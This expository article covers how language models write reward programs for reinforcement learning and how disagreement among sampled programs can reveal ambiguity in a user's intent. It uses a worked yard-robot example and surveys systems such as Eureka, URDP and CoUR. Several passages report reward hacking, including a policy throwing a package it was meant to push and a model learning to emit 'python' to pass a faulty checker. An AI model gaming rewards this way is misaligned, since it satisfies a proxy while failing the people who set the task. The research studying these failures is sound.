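# Uncertainty about the intended objective when reward functions are generated as programs

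## Reward programs and the intent behind them

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The reward comes from a function that engineers wrote by hand for decades. Since 2023, researchers have passed much of this work to language models, which read a description of a task and write a short piece of code. This code, called a reward program, takes a state, an action or a whole trajectory and returns a numerical reward.

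A reward program can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing. The intended objective is what the user actually wants, and no one has written it down in full. The program is a proxy reward, which may differ from the intended objective in ways that show up only when the agent meets a situation nobody thought about. One response is to generate several programs for the same task, treat each as a guess about the user's intent, and have the agent hold back or ask the user where the guesses differ.

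### Agents, policies and returns

A state describes the world at one moment, for example where a robot stands and what it carries. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state according to a transition rule. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follows. The return is the sum of the rewards along that trajectory,

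G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, transition rule, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and whatever the reward function leaves out has no influence on the result.

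### The yard robot

A user tells a robot in a yard to bring a crate to the dock quickly and keep off the grass. A language model might turn this instruction into the following program, R1, which runs once for each step the robot takes.

```python
def r1(surface, arrived):
    reward = -1              # each step costs time
    if surface == "grass":
        reward -= 2
    if arrived:
        reward += 10
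    return reward
```

The program is a fair reading of the instruction, but other readings are just as fair. The user may have mentioned grass because it was the only delicate surface that came to mind. R2 fits that reading by adding to R1 a reward of −20 for each cell of any surface that is neither path nor grass. Or the user may have meant "keep off" as a near-absolute ban, in which case a penalty of 2 is far too small. R3 fits that reading by changing R1's reward for each grass cell from −2 to −20.

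The robot has four plans. Plan A takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of wet concrete, which a builder poured that morning. Plan B takes 5 steps and crosses one cell of grass. Plan C takes 8 steps and stays on the path. In Plan D the robot stays put, so it pays no step cost and earns nothing. With no discounting (γ = 1), the returns are:

| Program | A: 4 steps, one wet concrete cell | B: 5 steps, one grass cell | C: 8 steps, path only | D: stays put |
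|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| R2 | −14 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| R3 | 6 | −15 | 2 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes R1 or R3 drives through the concrete, and one that maximizes R2 cuts across the grass. Maximizing any one of them alone never leads to Plan C, although C is the only delivery that avoids a heavy penalty under all three programs.

### The reward design problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives the standard formulation of the problem of choosing a reward function. It distinguishes the fitness function, which scores the agent's history by the standard that matters, from the reward function, which the agent learns from. The optimal reward function leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness across the environments of interest.

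The reward function need not look much like the fitness function. In one simulation, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every time step in which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions searched, the best penalized being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being only hungry (−0.01), and it beat every function that rewarded the relief of hunger alone. A difference between the written reward and the real standard is therefore not a defect in itself, provided the resulting behaviour is good.

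Singh and colleagues could compute fitness because they had defined it, but most designers cannot compute the objective they intend. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy that approximates them. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues accounted for the designer's fallibility by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

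*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures a proxy's error as the proxy reward minus the true reward. Suppose the user of the yard robot meant R2 and the designer shipped R1. The error summed over each plan is then 20 for Plan A and zero for Plans B, C and D. A designer who tested the robot on a dry day, with no fresh concrete in the yard, would have found nothing wrong.

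*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy can go wrong. In misweighting, the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations but weight them differently. If the user meant R3, then R1 is misweighted, since both programs count grass and differ only on how much it matters. In scope misspecification, the proxy covers only part of the domain. If the user meant R2, then R1 has this flaw because it has no term for concrete. In ontological misspecification, the proxy measures a concept by the wrong thing, as a program would if it counted green pixels as grass. The type of error affects the repair, since a designer can fix a weight by changing one number but has to think of concrete before writing a term for it.

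### How language models write and revise reward programs

To write a usable program, a language model needs the task description and the names of the variables the simulator exposes. *MLREF* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which begins "You are a reward engineer trying to write reward functions". This is followed by a request for a function that will help the agent learn the task, the expected format of the function's inputs, and some rules about data types so that the code compiles.

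Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for most later work. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cited a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and set out to automate the process. Their system gave GPT-4 the source code of the simulator, stripped down to the parts that define states and actions, and ran a search:

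1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs for the task.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
3. A fitness function F, supplied with the benchmark, scores each policy.
4. The system keeps the program with the highest score and adds a "reward reflection" to the prompt. This is a text record of how F and each component of the reward changed during training.
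5. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of that program, and the cycle repeats.

Each task had five runs of five rounds, with 16 programs per round, for a total of 400 programs. The final programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Without the reflection, the average normalized score on one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

Step 3 is the weak point for anyone interested in intent. F decides which program survives, so the search assumes that somebody has already turned the objective into a score. On many of the tasks, F was a simple test of success or failure. If F for the yard robot is speed of delivery, R1 and R3 tie for first place because both lead to Plan A, the fastest. The search discards R2, the only program with a term for wet concrete, because it leads to the slower Plan B.

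Ma and colleagues acknowledged that F "may not fully align with human intent". As a test, they had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and used those comments in place of the automatic reflection. The resulting policy ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 users, shown videos in random order, preferred it to the policy from the original search.

*Text2Reward*, the other system from 2023, was designed to revise reward programs in response to human comments (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). It gave the model a one-sentence goal and a compact description of the environment written as Python classes. The system ran the generated code and returned any error messages to the model, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. After training, the user watched a video of the policy and typed a reaction, and the model rewrote the program.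 Before any human feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

In one of their examples, an ordinary instruction proved ambiguous. A simulated four-legged robot was told to lie down, and it lay upside down. The user replied that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and the next program produced the correct pose. This kind of feedback corrects mistakes the user can see, but it comes after a full round of training and covers only the situations in the video. For example, the user has no reason to mention freshly poured concrete if the simulated yard has none.

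### What current systems do

Much recent work has improved the search for reward programs while keeping the fitness score. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the programs in a tree and decides which to revise next using Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against unexplored ones. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the language model's work into three roles: proposing unusual programs, making cautious repairs, and recombining good programs. It keeps a pool of the five best programs found so far. On six tasks where the original expert rewards score 1.0, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. Both RF-Agent and R2E select programs by a given task metric, so these are gains in meeting a known objective.

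Other groups have tried to do without a fitness metric. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a racing agent that would win while "maintaining good sportsmanship", which has no formula. They noted that designing a fitness metric is not necessarily easier than designing the reward. Instead, a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, compared pairs of trained agents, and a person commented on the winner of each round. All ten runs produced agents that met the limits on collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten runs did.

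Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed the person too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, derives its own performance metrics from the task description. It matched or beat Eureka in their experiments, though the average candidate program failed and good results took several runs. However, the metrics are another interpretation of the same text, so if the instruction does not mention concrete, they may well leave it out.

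The clearest evidence that a policy can succeed at a task without doing what was intended comes from Meta's *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward program produced a policy that threw the package to the target. The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to examine recordings of each policy, score it on separate subtasks and revise the reward code. On four whole-body tasks, it scored 0.70 on a measure of agreement with the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka, though its success rate was slightly lower. An early version succeeded every time on the package task but scored only 0.30 for agreement, because the humanoid shoved the box with its torso. GPT-4.1 assigned the agreement scores, so they too are a proxy for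 human judgment.

All these systems generate many reward programs for a task and deliver one. The task's candidate set is the finite set of programs generated for it. The rejected programs are not used after the search ends, so any information about what else the instruction could have meant is lost.

### Checks that train language models

Reward programs are used to train language models as well as robots. Training against automatically checkable outcomes is now the dominant method for the later stages of language model training, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), and the checks are reward programs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example that saves the model's code to a file, runs a set of unit tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. Passing these particular tests is a proxy for the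 intended objective, which is correct code.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measured how far a reward program can diverge from its intent. He wrote deliberately faulty checkers with realistic mistakes, such as accepting the first number anywhere in an answer, and ran simple optimizers against them. One optimizer reached an average reward of 0.967 on arithmetic problems, while only 15.4% of its answers passed a stricter check. With the strict check as the reward, the average reward and the pass rate were both 0.762. The setting was small and artificial, but faults also turn up in checkers that people use. In a survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. All four had the same intent, but they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of a reference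 answer.

### Uncertainty about intent, noise and disagreement among users

A planner can be unsure what reward a plan deserves for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. The yard robot has no information on whether the user minds tracks in the concrete, but the user knows, so the robot could find out by asking one question.

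Random noise is variation that remains even when the intent is clear, such as when a wheel slips and Plan A takes five steps, or a user rating a run presses the wrong button. Unlike a mistaken objective, noise tends to average out over many repetitions. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of training questions at random, the language model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%. They also report an experiment in which the checker consistently accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker, because the model could learn to produce the word.

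Disagreement among users is a different problem because there may be no single intent to discover. If a gardener and a dispatcher shared the yard robot, they could answer every question honestly and still want different routes, and asking either of them more questions would not resolve the conflict. In the Gran Turismo work, Ma and colleagues had ten people who knew the game compare pairs of drivers, and the raters agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. The disagreements probably reflect both careless labelling and real differences over what counts as sportsmanship, but the agreement rate does not separate the two. The yard robot example has only one user, which limits it to epistemic uncertainty.

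### Prior, posterior and calibrated caution

Probability gives a way to keep several programs in play. A prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities before some piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Here the possibilities are the programs in the candidate set, each standing for the claim that it expresses the intended objective. Bayes' rule connects the two distributions. For evidence e,

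P(Rᵢ | e) = P(e | Rᵢ) P(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ P(e | Rⱼ) P(Rⱼ).

The program posterior is each program's prior probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that program were right, with the results rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three yard programs start at one third each. The user then watches the robot cross a patch of grass and says nothing, which has probability 0.9 if R1 or R2 is right and 0.1 if R3 is. The posterior is about 47% each for R1 and R2 and 5% for R3. The silence nearly rules out R3, the strict reading of "keep off the grass", but it doesn't change the odds between R1 and R2, because those programs treat grass alike. Further crossings of grass would teach the robot nothing about concrete. Evidence also cannot raise the probability of a missing hypothesis, which is an objective that no program in the set expresses, such as a wish for quiet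 after dark.

A set of probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If the posterior above is calibrated, then over a hundred errands with the same posterior, Plan A would damage something the user cares about in roughly 47, and Plan B in roughly 5. Bayes' rule does not guarantee calibration, because the prior, or the guess about what silence means, can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

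Calibrated caution applies the same standard to behaviour. An agent has it if the rate at which it holds back or asks roughly matches the rate at which its plans would violate the user's intent. Matching the overall rate is not enough. If 10 plans in 100 would violate that intent, an agent that stops on 10 harmless plans has the right overall rate but still carries out all 10 violations, so the rates must match among risky plans and among safe plans separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant something close to this when they wrote that a robot must "know what it knows and what it doesn't".

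A robot that is too cautious loses reward, though one that isn't cautious enough leaves wheel tracks in the concrete. In the table, a robot that always falls back on Plan D never spoils a surface, but it earns 0 under every program, when the slow route round the path would have earned 2.

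## Sampling reward programs and measuring their disagreement

A language model asked twice for a reward program will usually write two different ones. Eureka keeps only the highest-scoring program from each batch. Learning about the user's intent from the whole batch requires comparing the programs. Comparing their code or their returns can mislead, because two programs can look different but behave alike, or assign very different returns but still rank the same plans highest.

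### From samples to groups

The procedure comes from research on code generation, where disagreement between sampled programs serves as a warning that the code may be wrong. The version below follows He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, with a filtering step for reward programs:

1. Send the same prompt to the model K times and collect K programs.
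2. Discard or repair the programs that do not run.
3. Run the remaining programs on the same N inputs and record every output.
4. Put two programs in the same group if their outputs match on all N inputs.
5. Divide the size of each group by the number of programs to get its frequency, pᵢ.

He and colleagues used ten programs and ten inputs per task. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to 0.6. For a reward program, a natural input is a complete trajectory, and the output is its return.

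The second step can remove a reading of the instruction along with the broken code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran each generated reward function on dummy inputs in a restricted environment. If it failed, they sent the error message back to the model, up to three times. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, they rejected 29 attempted revisions, mostly because the reply contained no usable function or the code imported a forbidden library. Those faults have nothing to do with intent, but a yard program that reads a variable called `wetness`, which the simulator does not provide, would fail the same check, and it might be the only program in the batch that accounted for the concrete. Repairing such a program keeps its reading of the instruction in the candidate set.

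Suppose ten working programs remain for the yard robot: eight behave like R1, one like R2 and one like R3. The group frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy condenses them into one number,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 when all the programs behave alike and 3.32 bits when ten programs all behave differently. Here it is 0.92 bits.

That figure depends on the test trajectories. If none of them crosses wet concrete, R1 and R2 return the same numbers and fall into one group of nine, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. If none crosses grass either, it drops to zero. The test trajectories therefore need to include situations that the user did not mention.

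The number of samples matters too. If the model writes a program like R2 one time in ten, a batch of ten will contain no such program about 35% of the time, and a batch of 16 about 19% of the time. A reading's absence from the batch is therefore weak evidence against that reading.

Counting programs ignores the probability that the model itself assigns to each one. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, tried both methods and got comparable results. One of their examples favours counting. A small model wrote three programs for the same task, all wrong and all different in behaviour. After normalization, its own probabilities for them were 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Entropy computed from those weights is almost zero, as if the model had settled on an answer, whereas three equal weights give the maximum for three groups,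 1.58 bits. (Sharma and David's formula omits the factor pᵢ before the logarithm. Under that version rare groups dominate, and the yard robot's score would be 6.97 bits.)

### Why text is a poor guide to behaviour

Comparing source code can misjudge how much programs disagree, although it takes less computation than running them. In Sharma and David's example, the programs had to count the passengers over 60, given strings of 15 characters in which the 12th and 13th characters hold the age. A stronger model wrote three correct programs that used different loops and variable names. The small model's three programs had almost identical text and differed only in which characters they read as the age. Text comparison would find more variety among the three correct programs, even though they all do the same thing.

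The yard programs have the same problem. Changing the grass penalty in R1 from 2 to 20 adds one character and produces R3. The two programs share more than 99% of their text, but Plan B's return is 3 under R1 and −15 under R3. A programmer could also rewrite R1 as a single line of arithmetic that always returns the same number as the original but shares little of its text.

Many systems also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs that differ only by a renamed variable or a reordered loop can get similar embeddings. But changing a 2 to 20 barely alters what the code is about, so the embeddings may well be similar in that case too.

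Running the programs avoids these errors but covers only the chosen inputs. Sharma and David instead used symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols that each stand for many possible values. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so their check stops at a fixed depth.

Grouping by exact outputs has a weakness of its own, because it treats a small difference as a complete one. He and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the groups are. In the simplest case, the distance dᵢⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which groups i and j give different outputs, with partial scores for some combinations of errors. They define two summaries:

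SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of groups, and

DSDE = Σ pᵢ d꜀ᵢ, summed over every group i other than c, the group that contains the first program sampled.

Semantic distance entropy (SDE) describes the whole batch. Its "dominant" variant, DSDE, describes how far the batch departs from the program that the user would receive. On the four yard plans, R1 differs from R2 only on Plan A and from R3 only on Plan B, so both distances are 1/4. R2 and R3 differ on both plans, so their distance is 1/2. SDE is then 0.045, while DSDE is 0.05 if the first sample is like R1 and 0.25 if it is like R2. He and colleagues likewise suggest that DSDE may need a representative first sample to beat SDE. They built both scores to predict faulty code, which a test suite can identify, but no such test exists for intent.

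### The mean and spread of returns

Groups and distances describe the batch as a whole, but a robot choosing between routes needs a figure for each plan. For a plan x, let Gₖ(x) be the return under program k. The mean return is

μ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ Gₖ(x),

and the standard deviation, which measures ensemble disagreement about the plan, is

σ(x) = √[(1/K) Σₖ (Gₖ(x) − μ(x))²].

Nine of the ten yard programs give Plan A a return of 6 and one gives it −14, for a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. Nine give Plan B a return of 3 and one gives it −15, for a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 5.4. Every program gives Plan C a return of 2 and Plan D a return of 0, so both have a standard deviation of 0. Plan A has both the highest mean and the most disagreement among programs.

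These figures are informative only if one unit of reward is worth the same in every program, which the prompt does not enforce. The next table shows what happens when the units or zero point of one program in the batch change but its preferences stay the same.

| Plan | Mean return | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if R2 is multiplied by 0.1 | Standard deviation if R3 adds 10 to every plan |
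|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wet concrete cell | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.22 | 7.0 |
| B: one grass cell | 1.2 | 5.4 | 5.37 | 2.4 |
| C: path only | 2.0 | 0 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| D: stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

### Scale, offset and shaping

Multiplying a reward program by a positive number changes neither its ranking of plans nor the ratios between differences in their returns. A robot trained on 0.1 × R2 should avoid the concrete just as one trained on R2 does. Yet scaling R2 by 0.1 cuts Plan A's standard deviation from 6 to 2.22, as if most of the disagreement about the concrete had been resolved. It also gives Plan C a spread of 0.54, although the relative value each program assigns to the path is unchanged.

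The mean also depends on the scale of the rewards. If R2 is multiplied by 3 instead of 0.1, Plan A's mean falls to 1.2 and Plan C's rises to 2.4, so the plan with the best average changes from A to C. SDE has the same problem because it is based on exact outputs. Multiplying R2 by 0.1 makes it differ from R1 on three plans instead of one, and SDE nearly doubles, from 0.045 to 0.0875. The same change lowers the standard deviation for Plan A, even though rescaling R2 doesn't affect which plans it prefers.

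A constant offset is a number added to the return of every plan. Suppose R3 gives a reward of 10 at the start of each errand, whatever the robot then does. This doesn't change how the plans compare under R3, but Plan B's standard deviation falls to 2.4 and Plan C's rises to 3. Anyone who treats a high standard deviation as a warning would now worry more about the path than about the grass.

A constant added at every step, however, can change which plan the program favours, because plans take different numbers of steps. If R1 paid an extra 2 per step, the 4-step Plan A would earn 14 and the 8-step Plan C would earn 18, so the program would favour Plan C merely because it is longer. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses of this kind can reward an agent for delaying the end of a task.

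Shaping adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, such as a small bonus for getting nearer to the dock. Wang and colleagues recall the condition, proved by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999, under which such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. With γ = 1, the bonuses along a route are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

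Suppose the potential is −4 where the yard robot starts and 0 whenever the errand ends. Shaping then adds 4 to every complete plan, however much the robot wanders, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. This works only if the potential is 0 however the errand ends. If the program instead rewards only the progress the robot has made, deliveries gain 4 and staying put gains nothing, which could make a delivery look worthwhile when it is not. Generated programs often break this condition. Wang and colleagues did not restrict theirs to the potential-based form, so they claim no guarantee that the shaping preserved the task's best policy.

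### Putting programs on a common footing

One correction compares only the order in which programs rank the plans. The four yard plans form six pairs. R1 and R2 disagree about three, R1 and R3 about two, and R2 and R3 about five. Dividing by six gives distances of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.83, which stay the same under any rescaling or constant offset. Grouping programs by ranking also puts R2 and 0.1 × R2 together, whereas exact matching separates them. On a benchmark where valid programs could produce different outputs, He and colleagues similarly grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they satisfied.

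Rankings discard the size of differences, so a ruined slab counts the same as a slightly late delivery. The Pearson distance, √[(1 − ρ)/2], keeps some of that information, where ρ is the correlation between the returns two programs give to the same plans. The distance is 0 if one program is a positive rescaling of the other plus an offset, and 1 if the two are exactly opposed. For the yard plans, it is 0.94 between R1 and R2, 0.63 between R1 and R3, and 0.91 between R2 and R3.

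Comparing rewards one step at a time requires first removing potential-based terms. The EPIC distance, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, converts each reward function to a standard form in which those terms cancel, then computes the Pearson distance between the results over a chosen set of transitions. The choice of transitions brings back the earlier problem with inputs, because R1 and R2 come out identical if no transition in the set touches concrete.

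These distances compare pairs of programs. To calculate a corrected spread for a single plan, the returns need a common unit. Dividing each program's returns by the gap between its best and worst plan gives standard deviations of 0.56 for Plan A, 0.37 for Plan B and 0.09 for Plan C. These figures no longer depend on the units of R2, but Plan C now has a nonzero spread because R2 and R3 contain large penalties, so the same delivery is a smaller fraction of their ranges.

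Every program ranks Plan C above Plan D, so a better choice for the yard robot is to shift and rescale each program's rewards so that Plan D scores 0 and Plan C scores 2. This multiplies 0.1 × R2 by ten, removes the 10 that R3 added, and restores the original figures of 6, 5.4 and 0. It also preserves the severity of each penalty relative to an ordinary delivery. The method assumes that an ordinary delivery is worth the same to the user under all three readings. Preferences alone cannot confirm that, and any other way of comparing reward sizes across programs needs an assumption of the same kind.

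### What the spread measures

Even a corrected standard deviation has several possible causes, and only one of them is uncertainty about the user's intent.

The instruction may be ambiguous. "Keep off the grass" does not specify what the robot should do about other delicate surfaces, and programs like R1 and R2 handle them differently. To test this, one can generate ten new programs from a prompt that adds that all other surfaces are safe to cross. If none of them is like R2, the disagreement over concrete probably came from the original wording.

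A coding error can look like a different interpretation of the objective. A program that tests for `"Grass"` with a capital letter never applies the grass penalty and gives Plan B a return of 5. Its outputs match those of a program for a user who does not mind the grass. A short test with a known answer would expose the mistake, such as checking one step on grass, which should receive a lower reward than one on the path.

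Reward programs that share a goal can still differ in the shaping rewards they use to guide learning. Potential-based differences disappear when complete plans are compared under the right end condition. Other bonuses can unintentionally make the programs disagree about which plan is best.

Temperature changes the spread of sampled programs even when the instruction stays the same. As a simplified illustration, suppose that halving the temperature squares each program's probability before rescaling. Frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015, and the chance that all ten samples are like R1 rises from 11% to 74%. Most batches would then show no disagreement, although the instruction is as ambiguous as before.

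When an instruction has several valid readings, a planner's uncertainty is epistemic, because the user has one reading in mind and the planner does not know which. Sharma and David build on work that separates a model's lack of knowledge from randomness, and they count "multiple valid answers" as randomness, which has no bearing on correctness. That makes sense for a programming exercise with several good solutions, but not for an instruction when the user intends only one of its readings.

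### How much depends on the program

Wang and colleagues compared how much results vary with the generated reward function and how much they vary with randomness in training. They used DoorKey-8×8, a task from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without reward shaping, the agent succeeded in 2.3% of episodes. With a reward function generated by a single request to the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, average success was 58.3%.

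To separate the two sources of variation, they first trained on one reward function with ten random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3%. They then trained on ten different reward functions with one seed, and the standard deviation was 47.5%. Because success rates range from 0 to 100%, a standard deviation this large means most of the functions either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

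Each estimate relies on a single fixed choice, so the two cannot be added as shares of a total. A second experiment trained all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five seeds. The reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. On KeyCorridor, a harder grid task, the share was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. It was 7% on Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, and 19% on Reacher, a simulated arm.

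Every DoorKey function had the same unambiguous goal, yet their success varied enormously. Policies trained on sampled programs can therefore differ greatly even when there is no uncertainty about what the user wants.

Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the functions. One was reward flooding, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. The other was mistakes about the environment or its programming interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A third fault, bonuses too small to guide learning, was rarer and harder to identify.

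They then tried to repair such faults by giving the model its previous code, the results of a short training run and a diagnosis. Success rose to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor. But the repair prompt also contained general advice on avoiding common faults, which the original prompt lacked. In a fairer test with three language models and two tasks, they gave both conditions the same advice and a complete description of the interface. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the estimates ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7. Each comparison used only ten seeds, so repair could still have a useful effect in some cases.

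In the fairer test, better instructions about the interface removed the interface errors from the accepted functions, which suggests that much of the variation due to those errors came from the prompt. The spread also differed greatly between models given the same prompt. For single-request functions on DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of success was 41.8% with Haiku 4.5, 28.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 1.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The task was equally clear in all three cases, so these differences reflect the models and their settings, along with some training noise.

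### URDP: using uncertainty to direct the search

Two systems compute an uncertainty score for generated reward code and use it while designing the reward. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earlier one, URDP. It treats a reward function as a set of components, each with a numerical weight called its intensity. R1 has three components, for time, grass and arrival, with intensities of 1, 2 and 10. The language model generates the components, and a separate numerical method tunes the intensities.

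In each round the model writes K = 16 reward functions. The uncertainty of a component r is

U(r) = 1 − (number of samples with a matching component) / K.

Two components match if their text similarity or embedding similarity exceeds 0.95. A component found in all 16 functions scores 0, and one found in four scores 0.75. The system also derives a score for each complete function from the scores of its components. When several functions are nearly the same, it keeps one at random and discards the others before training.

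For the ten yard programs, this formula gives the concrete penalty in R2 a score of 0.9, because only one program includes it. It would probably give the grass penalty a score of 0, because all ten programs have one and the lines that subtract 2 and 20 are about 99% the same as text. The score therefore reflects that one program added a consideration, but not that another weighted a shared one ten times more heavily. This is partly deliberate in URDP, since the numerical tuning will replace the weights. However, the tuning aims at the benchmark's success measure, which may not include how much the user cares about the grass.

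The tuning method is Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. Each trial requires training a policy, so the number of trials largely determines how much computation tuning takes. In the published version, a function with uncertainty U gets at most N × U trials, where N = 10, so a function scoring 0.8 gets up to eight trials and one scoring 0.2 gets up to two. This matches the text's explanation that uncertain functions should be explored more because they may contain something new.

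In the July 2025 preprint, Yang and colleagues also wrote that uncertain functions would get more trials, but their pseudocode divided N by U, which would have given 12.5 trials to the function scoring 0.8 and 50 to the one scoring 0.2. The published pseudocode and appendix both multiply N by U, so functions with higher uncertainty get more trials.

Uncertainty has a second effect inside the tuning, in the opposite direction. When the method considers a new set of intensities θ, it multiplies the expected improvement by

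w(θ) = exp[−Σₘ Uₘ(θₘ − θₘ*)²],

where θ* is the best set so far and m runs over the components. A move of one unit in the weight of a component with U = 0.9 reduces the expected improvement to 41% of its value. The same move for a component with U = 0.1 leaves 90%. An uncertain function thus gets more trials, but those trials stay closer to the best known weights of its uncertain components.

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 simulated robot tasks in three benchmarks. Given the same number of training runs, URDP scored 3.42 on the Isaac Gym tasks and Eureka scored 1.61, on a scale where expert rewards score 1.0. URDP's success rates on the other two benchmarks were 67.5% and 79.2%, compared with 46.6% and 44.9% for Eureka. URDP reached its best results with 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka. When they removed the uncertainty screening, the final results were similar but took more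 training runs, so the screening mainly saved computation.

Their most interesting finding for questions of intent is that many components scoring above 0.9 had no counterpart in the rewards that human experts had written for the same tasks, yet often helped. With 16 samples, a component scoring that high can have at most one match. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, for example, removing one such component, a penalty on angular velocity, and retraining lowered the task score. Loosening the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 also hurt performance on the one task where they tried it, because the system then discarded some good functions as duplicates.

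A component that appears only once in a batch can therefore be valuable, and a majority vote would have discarded it. But the benefit here was a higher score on a known measure. The experiment did not test whether rare components are more likely to match what a user wanted but left unsaid.

### CoUR: rewriting the uncertain parts

The second system, CoUR, defines uncertainty without counting matches. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gives each component the score

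U = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic),

where the two terms are its text similarity and its embedding similarity to other samples. If the higher of the two is 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.3. The system asks the language model for alternative versions of the components with high scores and keeps the most consistent one. It then tunes the components separately by Bayesian optimization, giving priority to the uncertain ones.

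URDP spends more trials on a function with unusual components, whereas CoUR rewrites an unusual component until it resembles the alternatives. Rewriting is reasonable if the component is a muddled version of a common idea, but if it expresses a less common reading of the instruction, rewriting may remove the evidence that this reading exists. Because the formula compares text, it would also give grass penalties of 2 and 20 an uncertainty of only about 0.01, even though one is ten times the other.

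CoUR scored 5.62 on the nine Isaac Gym tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka. On 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 65.6% of trials, compared with 55.3% for Eureka. Using the uncertainty scores reduced the number of training iterations CoUR needed to reach the same performance by 20% on average. The results of the two systems are hard to compare directly because Eureka's score on the Isaac Gym tasks is 1.61 in one paper and 2.66 in the other.

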